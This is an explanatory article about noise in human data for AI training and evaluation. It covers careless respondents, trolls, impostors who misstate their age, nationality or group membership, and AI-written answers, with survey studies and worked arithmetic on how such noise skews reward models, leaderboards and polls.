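# Noise in human data for AI: trolls, dishonest respondents and unverified self-reports

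## Where human data comes from and what counts as noise

Human data consists of the answers, ratings, labels and conversations that people supply and that developers use to train or evaluate AI models. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns from a very large amount of text. Developers then adjust it with human data. People write example answers, compare the model's responses, mark the harmful ones and vote for the model they prefer. Researchers also survey the public to find out what people want from such systems.

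Some of these contributors do not read the question. Others claim a nationality or a profession they do not have, type nonsense for fun, or paste in text that a chatbot wrote. Their input arrives in the same files and format as everyone else's. How well a collector can tell it apart depends a good deal on the source, because paid annotation platforms, opt-in survey panels and deployed apps attract different people and give the collector different facts about them.

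### Paid annotation platforms

An annotator is a person who labels or rates items, whether paid or not. Companies often do not hire the paid annotators whose work they train models on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited US workers directly for its early research, first on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an open marketplace for small online tasks, and later on the freelance site Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that outside "data work platforms" engage and manage the workers for more recent Claude models. In a typical contract, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more data from the early batches than from later ones because of quality problems. A contract of this kind for about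 $500,000 is considered small.

The workforce is very mixed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the start-up Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which works out to roughly $130 per contractor. Rates vary widely. On 4 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs found one platform advertising $24 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance and another advertising $300 (*The AI Training Rate Card*).

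At the lower end of the pay range, 160 US data workers reported a median of $15 an hour in a survey for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated completion time felt it was often too short for accurate work. The sample is small and cannot represent the whole industry, but these answers suggest that a hasty label may result from the deadline rather than the worker's attitude.

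A vendor can know a lot about a worker. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on this labour market, a copywriter sat through a webcam interview with an AI before Mercor offered her work. She then had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. Much less of this reaches the people who use the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gathered preferences from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a vendor, which set hourly pay between $28 and $90 by education and country. The research team wanted data that nobody could trace to an individual, so later users have to trust the vendor on who the annotators were. Tying pay to education and country also gives applicants a reason to misstate them.

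### Opt-in survey panels

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys for rewards such as cash or vouchers. For a random sample, the researcher instead picks the people, for example from a list of addresses.

Panels differ in how carefully they vet their members. Prolific, a platform that supplies paid participants for research, invites about 13% of applicants from its waiting list, and roughly 55% of those pass its checks, so about 7% of applicants get in. Prolific says that MTurk workers register themselves with less rigorous checks, and that marketplaces such as Cint and PureSpectrum have less control over who takes part because they draw people from several outside panels. Prolific competes with these firms, which may bias its comparison.

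Even a strict identity check verifies only a few facts. Prolific asks members for a live video selfie and an identity document, which is good evidence that a member is a real person. But a researcher who wants patients with a certain illness filters for participants who *reported* a diagnosis. This is a self-reported attribute, a fact about a contributor that the collector knows only because the contributor stated it. The researcher cannot easily check it, because Prolific gives out pseudonymous identifiers and keeps the names. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2016) reports four studies on MTurk, which found that a substantial number of participants misrepresented themselves to meet eligibility criteria.

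Survey panels and annotation platforms overlap, so the same person can answer a political poll and grade a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. They used Prolific (53) and MTurk (47) most. Of the 100 researchers, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs, 38 to train machine learning models and 33 for opinion surveys.

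### Production data

Production data is human data that a developer collects from ordinary use of a deployed app. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and many chatbots have thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures for each request, and Lambert notes that image companies train on which one the user picks. These users are unpaid and came for an answer or a picture, so they have little reason to lie about their profession, but also little to rate carefully.

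Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where anyone can compare models for free, including some that their developers have not yet released. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors may cast as many votes as they like. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of 1,799,991 Arena comparisons from April 2023 to August 2024. Each record contains the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, some measures of length and difficulty, and a scrambled identifier derived from the voter's network address. It does not include the voter's age, nationality or profession. The address does not reliably identify one person, because a whole office may share one and a single voter may use several. This lack of detail protects voters but makes them hard to check. It is partly deliberate, since LMArena, as the site then called itself,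 promised users that votes were "not connected to personally identifiable information".

### From a judgment to a reward model

Much human data takes the form of a choice between two responses. It reaches a model in five steps, which Lambert sets out in detail:

1. A developer gives a model a prompt and collects two responses.
2. An annotator reads both and marks the better one, often on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better".
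3. The developer usually reduces the mark to a pair, one response "chosen" and one "rejected". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale and still kept only the direction. A collection of such pairs is preference data.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the pairs. This is normally a language model altered to output a single number, a score for how good a response is.
5. The developer trains the chatbot against the reward model, so that responses with high scores become more likely.

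The mathematics of the fourth step comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let *d* be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would make this choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and training adjusts the scores to make −log p, the loss, as small as possible on average. Suppose that the reward model already rates the better response one point higher. If the annotator agrees, *d* is 1, p is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator clicks the wrong button, *d* is −1, p is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The push on the scores is proportional to 1 − p, so the mistaken click pushes them about 2.7 times as hard as the correct one, and in the wrong direction. The formula contains nothing about who clicked or why.

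### From votes to a ranking

Arena uses the same model but assigns a score to each AI model instead of each response. According to Chen and colleagues, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the first answer, the second, a tie or both bad. The site then reveals the names, and only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that averaging each model's win rate would ignore the strength of its opponents. Bradley–Terry scores take that strength into account. If model A beats model B in three votes out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten, even if the two have never met. A false vote between B and C therefore also changes the prediction for A.

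Arena lists a public model once it has at least 1,000 votes and its rating has stabilised. It has also published its ranking code, which is described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* and prints a confidence interval beside each rating.

### What counts as noise

Noise is the gap between what the collector recorded and what a sincere, attentive and correctly described contributor would have given. For example, an accountant who poses as a nurse may be sincere about each medical answer they carefully grade, but the dataset wrongly presents the grades as a nurse's judgment.

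Collectors have the recorded answer, but they usually have to infer the answer that the ideal contributor would have given. Some answers can be checked directly. A trap question, also called an attention check, has a correct answer that the researcher knows in advance, and an identity document can confirm a nationality. Otherwise researchers rely on indirect evidence such as response times, contradictions, repeated questions and comparisons between contributors. An estimate of how much noise a dataset contains therefore depends partly on the method used to produce it.

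What counts as noise also depends on the purpose of the task. Some developers want annotators to apply the developer's rules, so an answer that breaks them is an error. Others want the annotator's own judgment, and an unusual answer could be exactly what they are looking for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites Anthropic's early work, in which crowd workers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit and the researchers did not filter them by agreement.

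The ideal answer may not even exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people gave nearly random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. Many had no stable opinion and answered to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues think this problem mostly doesn't affect judgments of clear differences in quality, and worry more about value-laden judgments such as harmfulness.

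Sincere voters' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues looked at fourteen pairs of unchanged models that Arena voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while across the wider sample the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters had become harder to please but no worse at choosing between models, so the same vote meant something different a year later.

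### Random and systematic noise

Random noise consists of errors that cancel out over many answers. Systematic noise leans one way and does not cancel.

Suppose 900 sincere people answer a yes/no question and 432 say yes, so "no" wins with 52%. Then 100 people join who guess at random. About 50 of them will say yes, bringing the total to roughly 482 out of 1,000, and "no" still wins. At least 69 of the guessers would have to say yes to reverse the result, which happens about once in 10,000 tries. If all 100 newcomers say yes instead, the total is 532 and "yes" wins. In a larger survey with the same proportions, random guessers are even less likely to reverse the result, but newcomers who all say yes would still bring the "yes" share to 53.2%. For the same reason, a confidence interval on a leaderboard accounts for random variation but not for systematic bias in the votes.

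Random guesses balance out around 50% rather than around the true share, so they can still distort an estimate of something rare. If only 9 of the 900 sincere people had said yes, the guessers would have raised the apparent share from 1% to about 6%.

Real annotation errors often skew in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Part of that shift may have occurred because the people removed held different views from those who stayed.

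### The kinds of bad input

The kinds of bad input differ in motive, which the collector cannot see, and in the traces they leave in the data. The table also includes honest disagreement because it is most easily mistaken for bad input.

| Kind | Motive | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Careless responding: answering without reading or thinking | To finish quickly, or plain fatigue | Very short times, the same option all the way down, failed trap questions, different answers to a repeated question |
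| Impostor: falsely claiming an attribute | To qualify for paid work | Profile details that change between studies or conflict with documents or location; the answers themselves may look careful |
| Troll: giving wrong or offensive input on purpose | Amusement, or a wish to do harm | Absurd or extreme answers, insults, labels that are wrong too reliably to be guesses |
| AI-written answers: letting a model respond | To save effort or complete more tasks | Generic fluent prose, close similarity between workers, leftover formatting marks, very short times |
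| Honest disagreement (not noise) | None; the person has other values or reads the question differently | Answers that depart from the majority but stay the same when the question returns |

Different kinds of noise can leave the same traces. Velutharambath and colleagues asked 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers how they recognized them. An AI-like style and unusually fast completion were each mentioned 28 times, but speed is just as typical of a person clicking at random. One respondent can also fit several categories, such as an impostor with no medical training who asks a chatbot to supply the expertise.

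A filter that treats disagreement with the majority as a fault can wrongly flag honest contributors as unreliable (false positives). Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, the two will disagree even though both answer sincerely. Asking the same question twice helps to distinguish an honest dissenter from a careless annotator, who will often change the answer, but it does little to catch a practised impostor, whose answers can be just as consistent.

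## Careless answers

*More than just noise* (2026) defines careless responding, or insufficient effort responding, as failing to read or adequately process an item, so that the answer does not reflect where the person really stands. A careless contributor is not trying to mislead anyone.

Unlike careless respondents, liars usually have to read the question to know which false answer will serve them. People who make honest errors also read it, but still get it wrong. In *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) asked people whether they had used a household cleaner on bare skin. Some said yes and explained that they had washed their hands with antibacterial soap, because they understood "household cleaner" more broadly than the researchers did. Better wording would have prevented that error, but it wouldn't stop someone from clicking "yes" without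 reading the question.

A tired annotator who compares pairs of chatbot answers but reads only the first half of each answer is harder to classify. She thinks about what she reads and has no wish to deceive. If one answer has a mistake in its first paragraph, she reaches the same verdict as an attentive reader, but she misses a mistake in the last paragraph. She is careless under the definition above, because she has not adequately processed the item, yet many of her labels are fine. Her errors are systematic, since they favour answers with good openings. If the same pair comes back, she will probably read the same half and make the same choice, so a consistency check would not detect her. A trap question would catch her only if its crucial words came in the second half.

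### How researchers measure carelessness

Researchers cannot watch people read the questions, so they look for signs of carelessness in the data. In *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, Raynes and Marlar (2026) applied automatic pass/fail flags to two surveys from 2025. One had 2,220 respondents from a panel that the polling company Gallup recruits by random sampling. The other had 7,069 respondents from seven opt-in vendors. The table shows the share of respondents who failed some of the main flags.

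| Sign | Gallup's measure | Opt-in vendors | Gallup's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Finished in less than a third of the median time | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Speeding by page | Took under 3 seconds per question on more than half of the pages | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Straightlining: picking the same option throughout | Unusually long run of identical answers | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Yea-saying: agreeing with everything | Most positive option on at least two thirds of 48 questions | 0.8% | 0.1% |
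| Gibberish | ChatGPT judged a written answer clearly invalid | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Contradiction | Gave two different household sizes | 5.2% | 2.8% |

A failed flag does not prove that a person was careless. Gallup also flagged anyone who took more than ten times the median time, and 7.4% of its own panel failed this check, against 3.0% of opt-in respondents. More than half of those slow panel members failed no other flag, and they may have left the survey open and come back later. Speeding is better evidence of carelessness, because panel members who finished in under a third of the median time failed about four other flags on average. Raynes and Marlar tried seven rules based on speeding and other key flags, and these marked between 1% and 2.4% of the panel. The comparison with opt-in vendors is rough because the two questionnaires differed, and Gallup has an interest in showing that its panel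 is better.

Some people choose whichever option is listed first, which researchers call a primacy effect. If "approve" is at the top, this looks the same as yea-saying. Shuffling the options separates the two, because a person who follows position will pick "disapprove" when it comes first, while a yea-sayer will still approve. A developer can run the same test on preference data by swapping which response appears first.

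### Pew's study of bogus respondents

The largest test of these habits comes from Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources, with at least 10,000 from each. It classed respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, gave several written answers that did not fit the question, or approved of everything.

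By this standard, 7% of respondents from a crowdsourcing platform were bogus, as were 4% to 6% from three opt-in panels. The rate was 1% in each of two panels that recruit from randomly drawn home addresses. These figures measure carelessness imperfectly, because the four criteria flag some people who lied about where they lived and miss careless people who clicked "disapprove" every time.

In their written answers, some of these people put "Great product" whatever the question was, as if they thought they were taking part in market research, which is what many surveys on such platforms are. When asked what elected leaders in Washington should get done, some pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington, apparently after typing the question into a search engine.

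Bogus respondents also tended to give positive answers. Of these respondents, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of the health care law known as Obamacare, an unlikely combination. This is partly because respondents could be classed as bogus for approving of everything, so Kennedy and colleagues also ran the analysis without those people. Among the remaining bogus respondents who had taken the survey more than once, 80% still approved of the health law, compared with about half of the public, and 42% had a favourable view of Vladimir Putin, compared with about 9% of Americans. In a follow-up experiment with shuffled options, the people who approved of everything continued to do so, which rules out the explanation that they were simply choosing whichever option came first.

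The usual checks missed most of the bogus respondents. Of these respondents, 84% passed a trap question that told them to choose "Silver", and 87% passed a check for speed. This may be partly because someone who looks for the positive option has to read at least the options.

### Why yea-saying inflates results

Let *p* be the share of sincere respondents who say yes to a question, *b* the share of the sample that is bogus, and *q* the share of bogus respondents who say yes. The survey then overstates the true figure by

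b × (q − p)

Suppose that 42% of sincere respondents approve of a president and 6% of the sample is bogus. If the bogus respondents guess at random between yes and no, about half of them approve and the error is about half a percentage point. If 78% of them approve, the error is just over 2 points. Pew's results were similar. After Kennedy and colleagues removed the bogus respondents, the share who thought the country was "generally headed in the right direction" fell by 2 points in the opt-in panels and by 4 on the crowdsourcing platform, but did not change in the address-based panels. Answers about gun laws and party affiliation, where no option is obviously the positive one, barely changed.

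An error of 2 points hardly matters in a single approval rating, but such errors matter a great deal when a survey measures something rare. If 1% of people do something, the same yea-sayers raise the reported share to 5.6%. In later Pew surveys, 19% of opt-in respondents said they had served in the military, against a benchmark of 8% (Kennedy's lecture *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*).

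The same arithmetic applies to annotation. If 1% of a chatbot's replies contain dangerous instructions and 6% of the labels come from people who mark 78% of everything as harmful, about four in five of the "harmful" labels will be wrong, even if all the other annotators are perfect.

### Did people drink bleach?

In June 2020 the CDC, the US public health agency, published results from an opt-in survey about cleaning during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the respondents, 39% reported at least one risky practice, such as washing food with bleach. About 4% said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent infection, 4% said they had done so with soapy water, and 4% with household cleaner.

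Litman and colleagues repeated the survey that summer with the same wording and the same sample provider, on 600 people and then on another 688. They again got 4% for each of the three practices, but they had added checks that asked respondents to pick the word most closely related to another word and to answer questions to which only "no" made sense. In the first sample, 12% said they knew the meaning of "wuttlet", an invented word, and 6% said they had suffered a fatal heart attack.

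In the first sample, 23% of people failed at least one check. Of those, 38% reported drinking or gargling at least one of the three liquids, compared with 1.3% of everyone else. Removing the people who failed a check cuts the rate from about 10% to 1.3%, or roughly six people.

In the second sample, the researchers also asked follow-up questions. Twelve people had passed the first checks and still reported swallowing a cleaning product. Only three confirmed that they had meant to say so, and two of those had swallowed it by accident. The third claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and typed a random string of letters when asked for details.

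The rate reached zero only in the second sample, partly because Litman and colleagues counted people who did not confirm their answer as problematic. Several of the researchers also work for CloudResearch, which sells tools for screening respondents. Still, the drop in the first sample does not depend on the follow-up questions. In the second sample, where people were also asked to describe what they had done, nobody gave a convincing account of drinking cleaner to avoid the virus. Litman and colleagues conclude only that this was too rare for a national survey to detect, not that nobody did it.

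Carelessness also produced a false link between risky cleaning and ill effects. The CDC had found that people who cleaned in risky ways reported more ill effects from cleaning products. In the first repeat, risky cleaning explained 27% of the variation in the number of symptoms among people who failed the checks, but only 3.5% among the rest. People who say yes to every question report both risky cleaning and symptoms, which makes the two look related.

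### Differences between platforms

In recent comparisons, carelessness differs greatly between platforms, and MTurk usually does worst. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Attentive people who agree with one should disagree with the other, so their answers should correlate negatively. For the pair about talking, the correlation was −0.48 on Prolific, −0.56 on Connect (CloudResearch's own platform) and +0.46 on MTurk.

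On MTurk, 26 of the 27 pairs of contradictory statements had a significant positive correlation. Random clicking would only have pulled the correlations towards zero. Kay explains that careless people tend to repeat one option or move between two neighbouring ones, so they agree with both statements in a pair. This kind of carelessness can reverse the direction of a real correlation. After Kay removed the 47% of the sample who had sped, straightlined or failed trap questions, two thirds of the pairs were still positively correlated. 27% of these workers answered "English" when Kay asked whether they were a large language model.

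MTurk does have some good workers. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested more than 1,300 people in 2024 with five check questions, such as whether a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. In the main experiment, fewer than 20% of ordinary workers got all five right, compared with at least 90% of "Master" workers, whom Amazon selects for past performance. Shimoni and Axelrod also asked each question twice in different words. The average correlation between a person's two sets of answers was about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for workers hired without any requirement.

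Hiring only workers with an approval rate of 95% or more made almost no difference. In *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) suggest that careless workers keep high approval rates because academic researchers are normally expected to pay everyone who finishes a study. Workers may also have learned to recognize common attention checks. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025), MTurk users did reasonably well on familiar checks, but most failed a less familiar one.

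Some published estimates of the share of careless respondents on MTurk are too extreme. Kay cites one of 97%, by Webb and Tangney. The researcher Justin Sulik objects, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, that Webb and Tangney used raw data without basic quality checks and counted people who had not finished the study. His objection applies less to Kay, who found contradictions even after screening.

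The broadest comparison is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. Panels that recruit their own members did better on nearly all measures than hybrid networks, and hybrids did better than marketplaces that combine outside panels. These differences were several times larger than the effect of AI agents or AI-assisted answers. Prolific is one of the firms that benefit from this result, and its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, writes that his research team ran the study with outside collaborators. However, *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) used people in a laboratory as a benchmark and also found high quality on some platforms but not on others.

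Attentive panels can be less representative. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Prolific and CloudResearch supplied better data than the marketplace Lucid, but less representative samples. MTurk did badly on both data quality and representativeness.

### Pay and time limits

People who earn a fixed sum per task can raise their hourly wage by working faster. If a task pays 50 cents, a worker who spends three minutes on it earns $10 an hour, while one who rushes through it in a minute earns $30 but gives the buyer a worse answer. MTurk allows payments as low as one cent per assignment, and Kay cites a 2016 estimate that 61% of assignments paid less than 10 cents. *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding* (2025) cites earlier research in which crowd workers often used strategies to save time and effort, and notes that attention falls as surveys get longer.

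A time limit can have the same effect on someone who would rather work slowly. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, many US data workers said their estimated completion times were too short for accurate work. An annotator who has four minutes to judge two long answers that take six minutes to read must either skim or exceed the estimate. The same survey found that 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. For someone with the median wage of $15 an hour and the median 29 paid hours a week, three unpaid hours lower the real rate to about $13.60. Unpaid waiting gives workers a reason to accept whatever arrives, including tasks they have not been trained for. These are the workers' own reports, though, and we cannot tell from them how many labels would change with a longer deadline.

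Low pay cannot explain all of the differences between platforms. Kay paid every participant $1.15, a rate of about $8 an hour, and still got contradictory answers on MTurk and mostly coherent ones elsewhere. Shimoni and Axelrod likewise paid Masters and ordinary workers the same. How a platform selects and screens its workers seems to matter at least as much. Poor answers can also raise the cost of a study. Kay cites a 2023 comparison in which base pay was the same on both platforms, but each high-quality respondent cost $4.36 on MTurk and $1.90 on Prolific.

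## False claims about nationality, age and group membership

A contributor who reads every question carefully can still spoil a dataset by misstating their country, age or ethnicity, because the false information distorts comparisons between groups. If a developer wants to know whether older people prefer shorter answers, a 30-year-old who claims to be 65 will have their sincere preferences counted as an older person's.

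### Why these claims go unchecked

Most collectors learn a contributor's age, nationality or ethnicity by asking. Even carefully recruited panels rely on self-reports. *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues, 2019) used a US panel that recruits by random sampling, but its members still report their own demographic details on a multiple-choice form. An app typically asks for a date of birth when a user opens an account and stores whatever the person types.

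Checking such claims costs money and drives contributors away. *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer, 2017) describes a study that asked for MTurk workers who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 people started it. When the researcher asked for a screenshot as proof, all but 33 dropped out. Many had presumably lied, but some may have found the request a nuisance or not wanted to connect a public profile to their answers.

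A passport is good evidence of citizenship, but whoever collects a copy has to store it securely to protect the person's privacy. There is often no document that shows religion, ethnicity or upbringing. Ethnicity also depends partly on how people describe themselves, so a researcher may have no better evidence of it than the person's own answer.

### How screeners reward false claims

A screener is a question that decides who may take a study. If a study pays only dog owners, people without dogs have a reason to say they own one. Chandler and Paolacci found that MTurk workers made false claims when a study stated its criteria openly, and also when they could guess the criteria after an earlier rejection or from experience with similar studies.

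Some workers who fail a screening retake it with different answers. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues needed regular customers of burger restaurants, and 1,754 people passed the three screening questions. Of these, 149 had made several attempts. Another 100 people tried repeatedly but never found the right combination of answers. A different project included one study for smokers over 50 and another for active athletes under 35. In the smokers' study, 17% of the respondents had worker accounts that also appeared in the athletes' study.

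Workers also share tips. On one forum, a worker warned others that they had to be in a romantic relationship to pass a screener. Forum users sometimes oppose cheating, though. When Sharpe Wessling and colleagues offered a $1 bonus for guessing the number of gumballs in a jar, someone posted the answer, but other users criticized the post and a moderator removed it within minutes.

To measure how many people lie to get into paid studies, Sharpe Wessling and colleagues first asked 1,108 US workers about their age, religion, pets and possessions, when the workers had nothing to gain from any particular answer. Later they invited the same workers to paid studies that were open only to certain people, and counted as an impostor anyone who changed an earlier answer to get in. For most of the studies, they also ran a version that asked the same question but admitted everyone, to see how often answers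 change through error or a real change in circumstances.

| Requirement | Met it according to earlier answers | Impostors among paid respondents | Changed their answer when everyone was admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | Not tested |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | Not tested |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
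| Female | 49% | 25% | 0% |

The last column is the best evidence that most of these changes were lies, because similar workers answering the same question almost never changed their answer when there was no reward. In the study for women, the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, so the difference between 25% and 0% cannot come from who took part.

Impostors can make up a large share of a study even if most people don't lie. They did so in the kayak study mainly because the panel had so few kayak owners. About 930 panel members had not reported owning a kayak, and about 121 impostors took the study, so roughly 13% of the non-owners lied to get in. Many of the others may never have seen the invitation. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues report that 89% of those who had the opportunity to lie did so, but they calculate this by dividing the impostors' share of the study by the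 non-owners' share of the panel, which does not measure how many non-owners lied.

Other experiments found lower rates. Hydock (2017), in *Assessing and overcoming participant dishonesty in online data collection*, posted a 50-cent MTurk survey headed "WOMEN ONLY" and warned workers that they risked rejection if their past answers contradicted this. He then looked them up in a database of about 45,000 workers. Of the 240 he found, 31 (12.9%) had previously said they were male. Nine of those 31 also gave their gender as male at the end of the survey, so they had probably overlooked or ignored the heading. The other 22, about 9% of the 240, look like impostors.

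Hydock also tried hiding the requirement. He paid workers 10 cents to answer twelve short questions, including one about gender, and sent those who said they were female on to the main survey. Only 1.9% of those he could look up had previously said they were male. In a survey for people over 35, the rate of such mismatches was 10.5% when he announced the requirement and zero when he hid it. Paying for the screening questions removes some of the incentive to lie, and mixing the important question with eleven others makes it harder for workers to know which answer would qualify them.

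CloudResearch reports a much higher rate than Hydock's. It says that 44% of the people who entered a study advertised as "for men only" had consistently given their gender as female before. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but both figures may be right, since the pay, the warning and the pool of workers can all affect the rate.

### Does higher pay attract more lies?

The MTurk studies don't show whether ordinary people behave the same way. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 2,275 US adults from a panel that represents the country much better than MTurk does. Participants were invited to take a one-minute survey about vaccines. One group could take part if they had ever had any vaccine, which covers nearly everyone. Other groups qualified only if they had had a flu vaccine in the past six months, or only if they had not. The payment for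 these groups was $5, $10 or $20.

In the first group, 52.2% said they had recently had a flu vaccine. The figure rose to 63.1% when only recently vaccinated people could earn the $5. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 11 in every 100 people gave a false answer to qualify. Since about 48 in every 100 were ineligible, that is 22.8% of the ineligible. Across the six groups with a restriction, the estimates ranged from 10.5% to 22.8%. This method cannot identify individual liars, but it works without knowing anyone's true vaccination status.

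Higher pay did not increase the lying. Among people who had to claim a recent vaccine, the estimated rate of lying was 22.8% at $5 and 20.7% at $20. Perhaps some people will lie for $5 and others won't lie for any of the amounts offered. Paying less for human data may therefore not reduce the number of impostors. But Fernandez Lynch and colleagues tested only three amounts, in a survey where nobody could catch a liar, so their result may not extend to a contract worth thousands of dollars. They also could not rule out that some people gave a false answer to be helpful.

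### How impostors answer the other questions

False claims matter more because impostors don't answer like the people they pretend to be. Sometimes they seem to guess what such a person would say. In the study for women, Sharpe Wessling and colleagues asked people to choose between phone cases and estimated how much each feature added to a case's appeal. Compared with black, pink scored −0.53 among women, −8.72 among men who answered as men, and +1.85 among men posing as women. The impostors rated pink higher than the women did, apparently because they were acting out a stereotype.

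In other cases impostors seem to give their own opinion. People who falsely claimed a Catholic upbringing agreed less with a statement by Pope Francis than people who were raised Catholic (3.38 against 3.93 on a five-point scale). Impostors may also try to seem interested. In a study of fibre supplements for people over 50, 8% of impostors (average age 33) said they would buy none of the products, compared with 25% of eligible respondents.

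Fernandez Lynch and colleagues looked for the same effect in three questions about attitudes to vaccines and found no significant difference between groups with and without a reason to lie. So impostors can raise a result, lower it or leave it almost unchanged, and to correct for them a researcher needs to know both how many there are and how they answered.

### Why small groups suffer most

Suppose 10,000 people take a survey and 200 of them belong to a particular group. All 200 say so, but 3% of the other 9,800, or 294 people, falsely claim to belong. Of the 494 people who report membership, only 200, or about 40%, belong to the group.

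These 494 people then answer a yes/no question. If 10% of the real members and 50% of the impostors say yes, that gives 20 yes answers from members and 147 from impostors. The group appears to say yes 34% of the time, more than three times the true rate of 10%.

In general, let *g* be the share of the sample that belongs to the group and *f* the share of everyone else who falsely claims to belong. Let *m* be the share of real members who say yes and *i* the share of impostors who do. If every real member says so, the share of claimants who are real is

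g / (g + f(1 − g))

and the group's apparent "yes" rate is

(g × m + f(1 − g) × i) / (g + f(1 − g))

The size of the error depends mostly on the size of the group. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people belonged to it, the same 3% of the others would produce only 150 impostors. About 97% of the claimants would be real, and the apparent "yes" rate would be 11%. As with other systematic noise, a bigger survey would not reduce this error.

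Burnette and colleagues encountered false claims of group membership when they used MTurk to study eating disorders among transgender people, a case Donegan and Gillan (2022) discuss in *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health*. In the screening questions, 16% of workers said they were transgender, compared with about 0.6% of the US population. If MTurk workers were like the rest of the country, only about one in 27 of those who said so would have been telling the truth. The real share among MTurk workers may well have been higher, but probably not high enough to explain the 16%.

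Burnette and colleagues tried to conceal the requirement and blocked repeat attempts from the same network address. Donegan and Gillan think workers learned the requirement anyway, either from one another or by changing their network address and trying again. Burnette's team excluded 91% of more than 3,000 people. One check, for contradictory answers about age and gender identity, cut the sample from 2,413 to 1,240. It may have removed some real members too, since a person can describe their gender differently on two forms without lying.

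### Submarine licences and the Holocaust

Pollsters can detect false answers by asking about something that is almost never true, which is useful because they usually cannot look up what respondents said in earlier surveys. In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a class SSGN submarine, a type of nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans with one rounds to zero. Twelve percent of respondents under 30 said yes. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of those who did not.

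The submarine question does not show whether respondents' claims about their age and ethnicity are also false. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at the Center, offers two explanations for false claims to be Hispanic in Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*. Some respondents may say they are Hispanic because they expect it to help them get through the screening. Others may tick "yes" without thinking. The second group would probably also say yes to the submarine question, so yea-saying alone could produce part of the link between the two answers. Yea-saying explains the result for young adults less well, because people do not usually report their age by answering yes or no.

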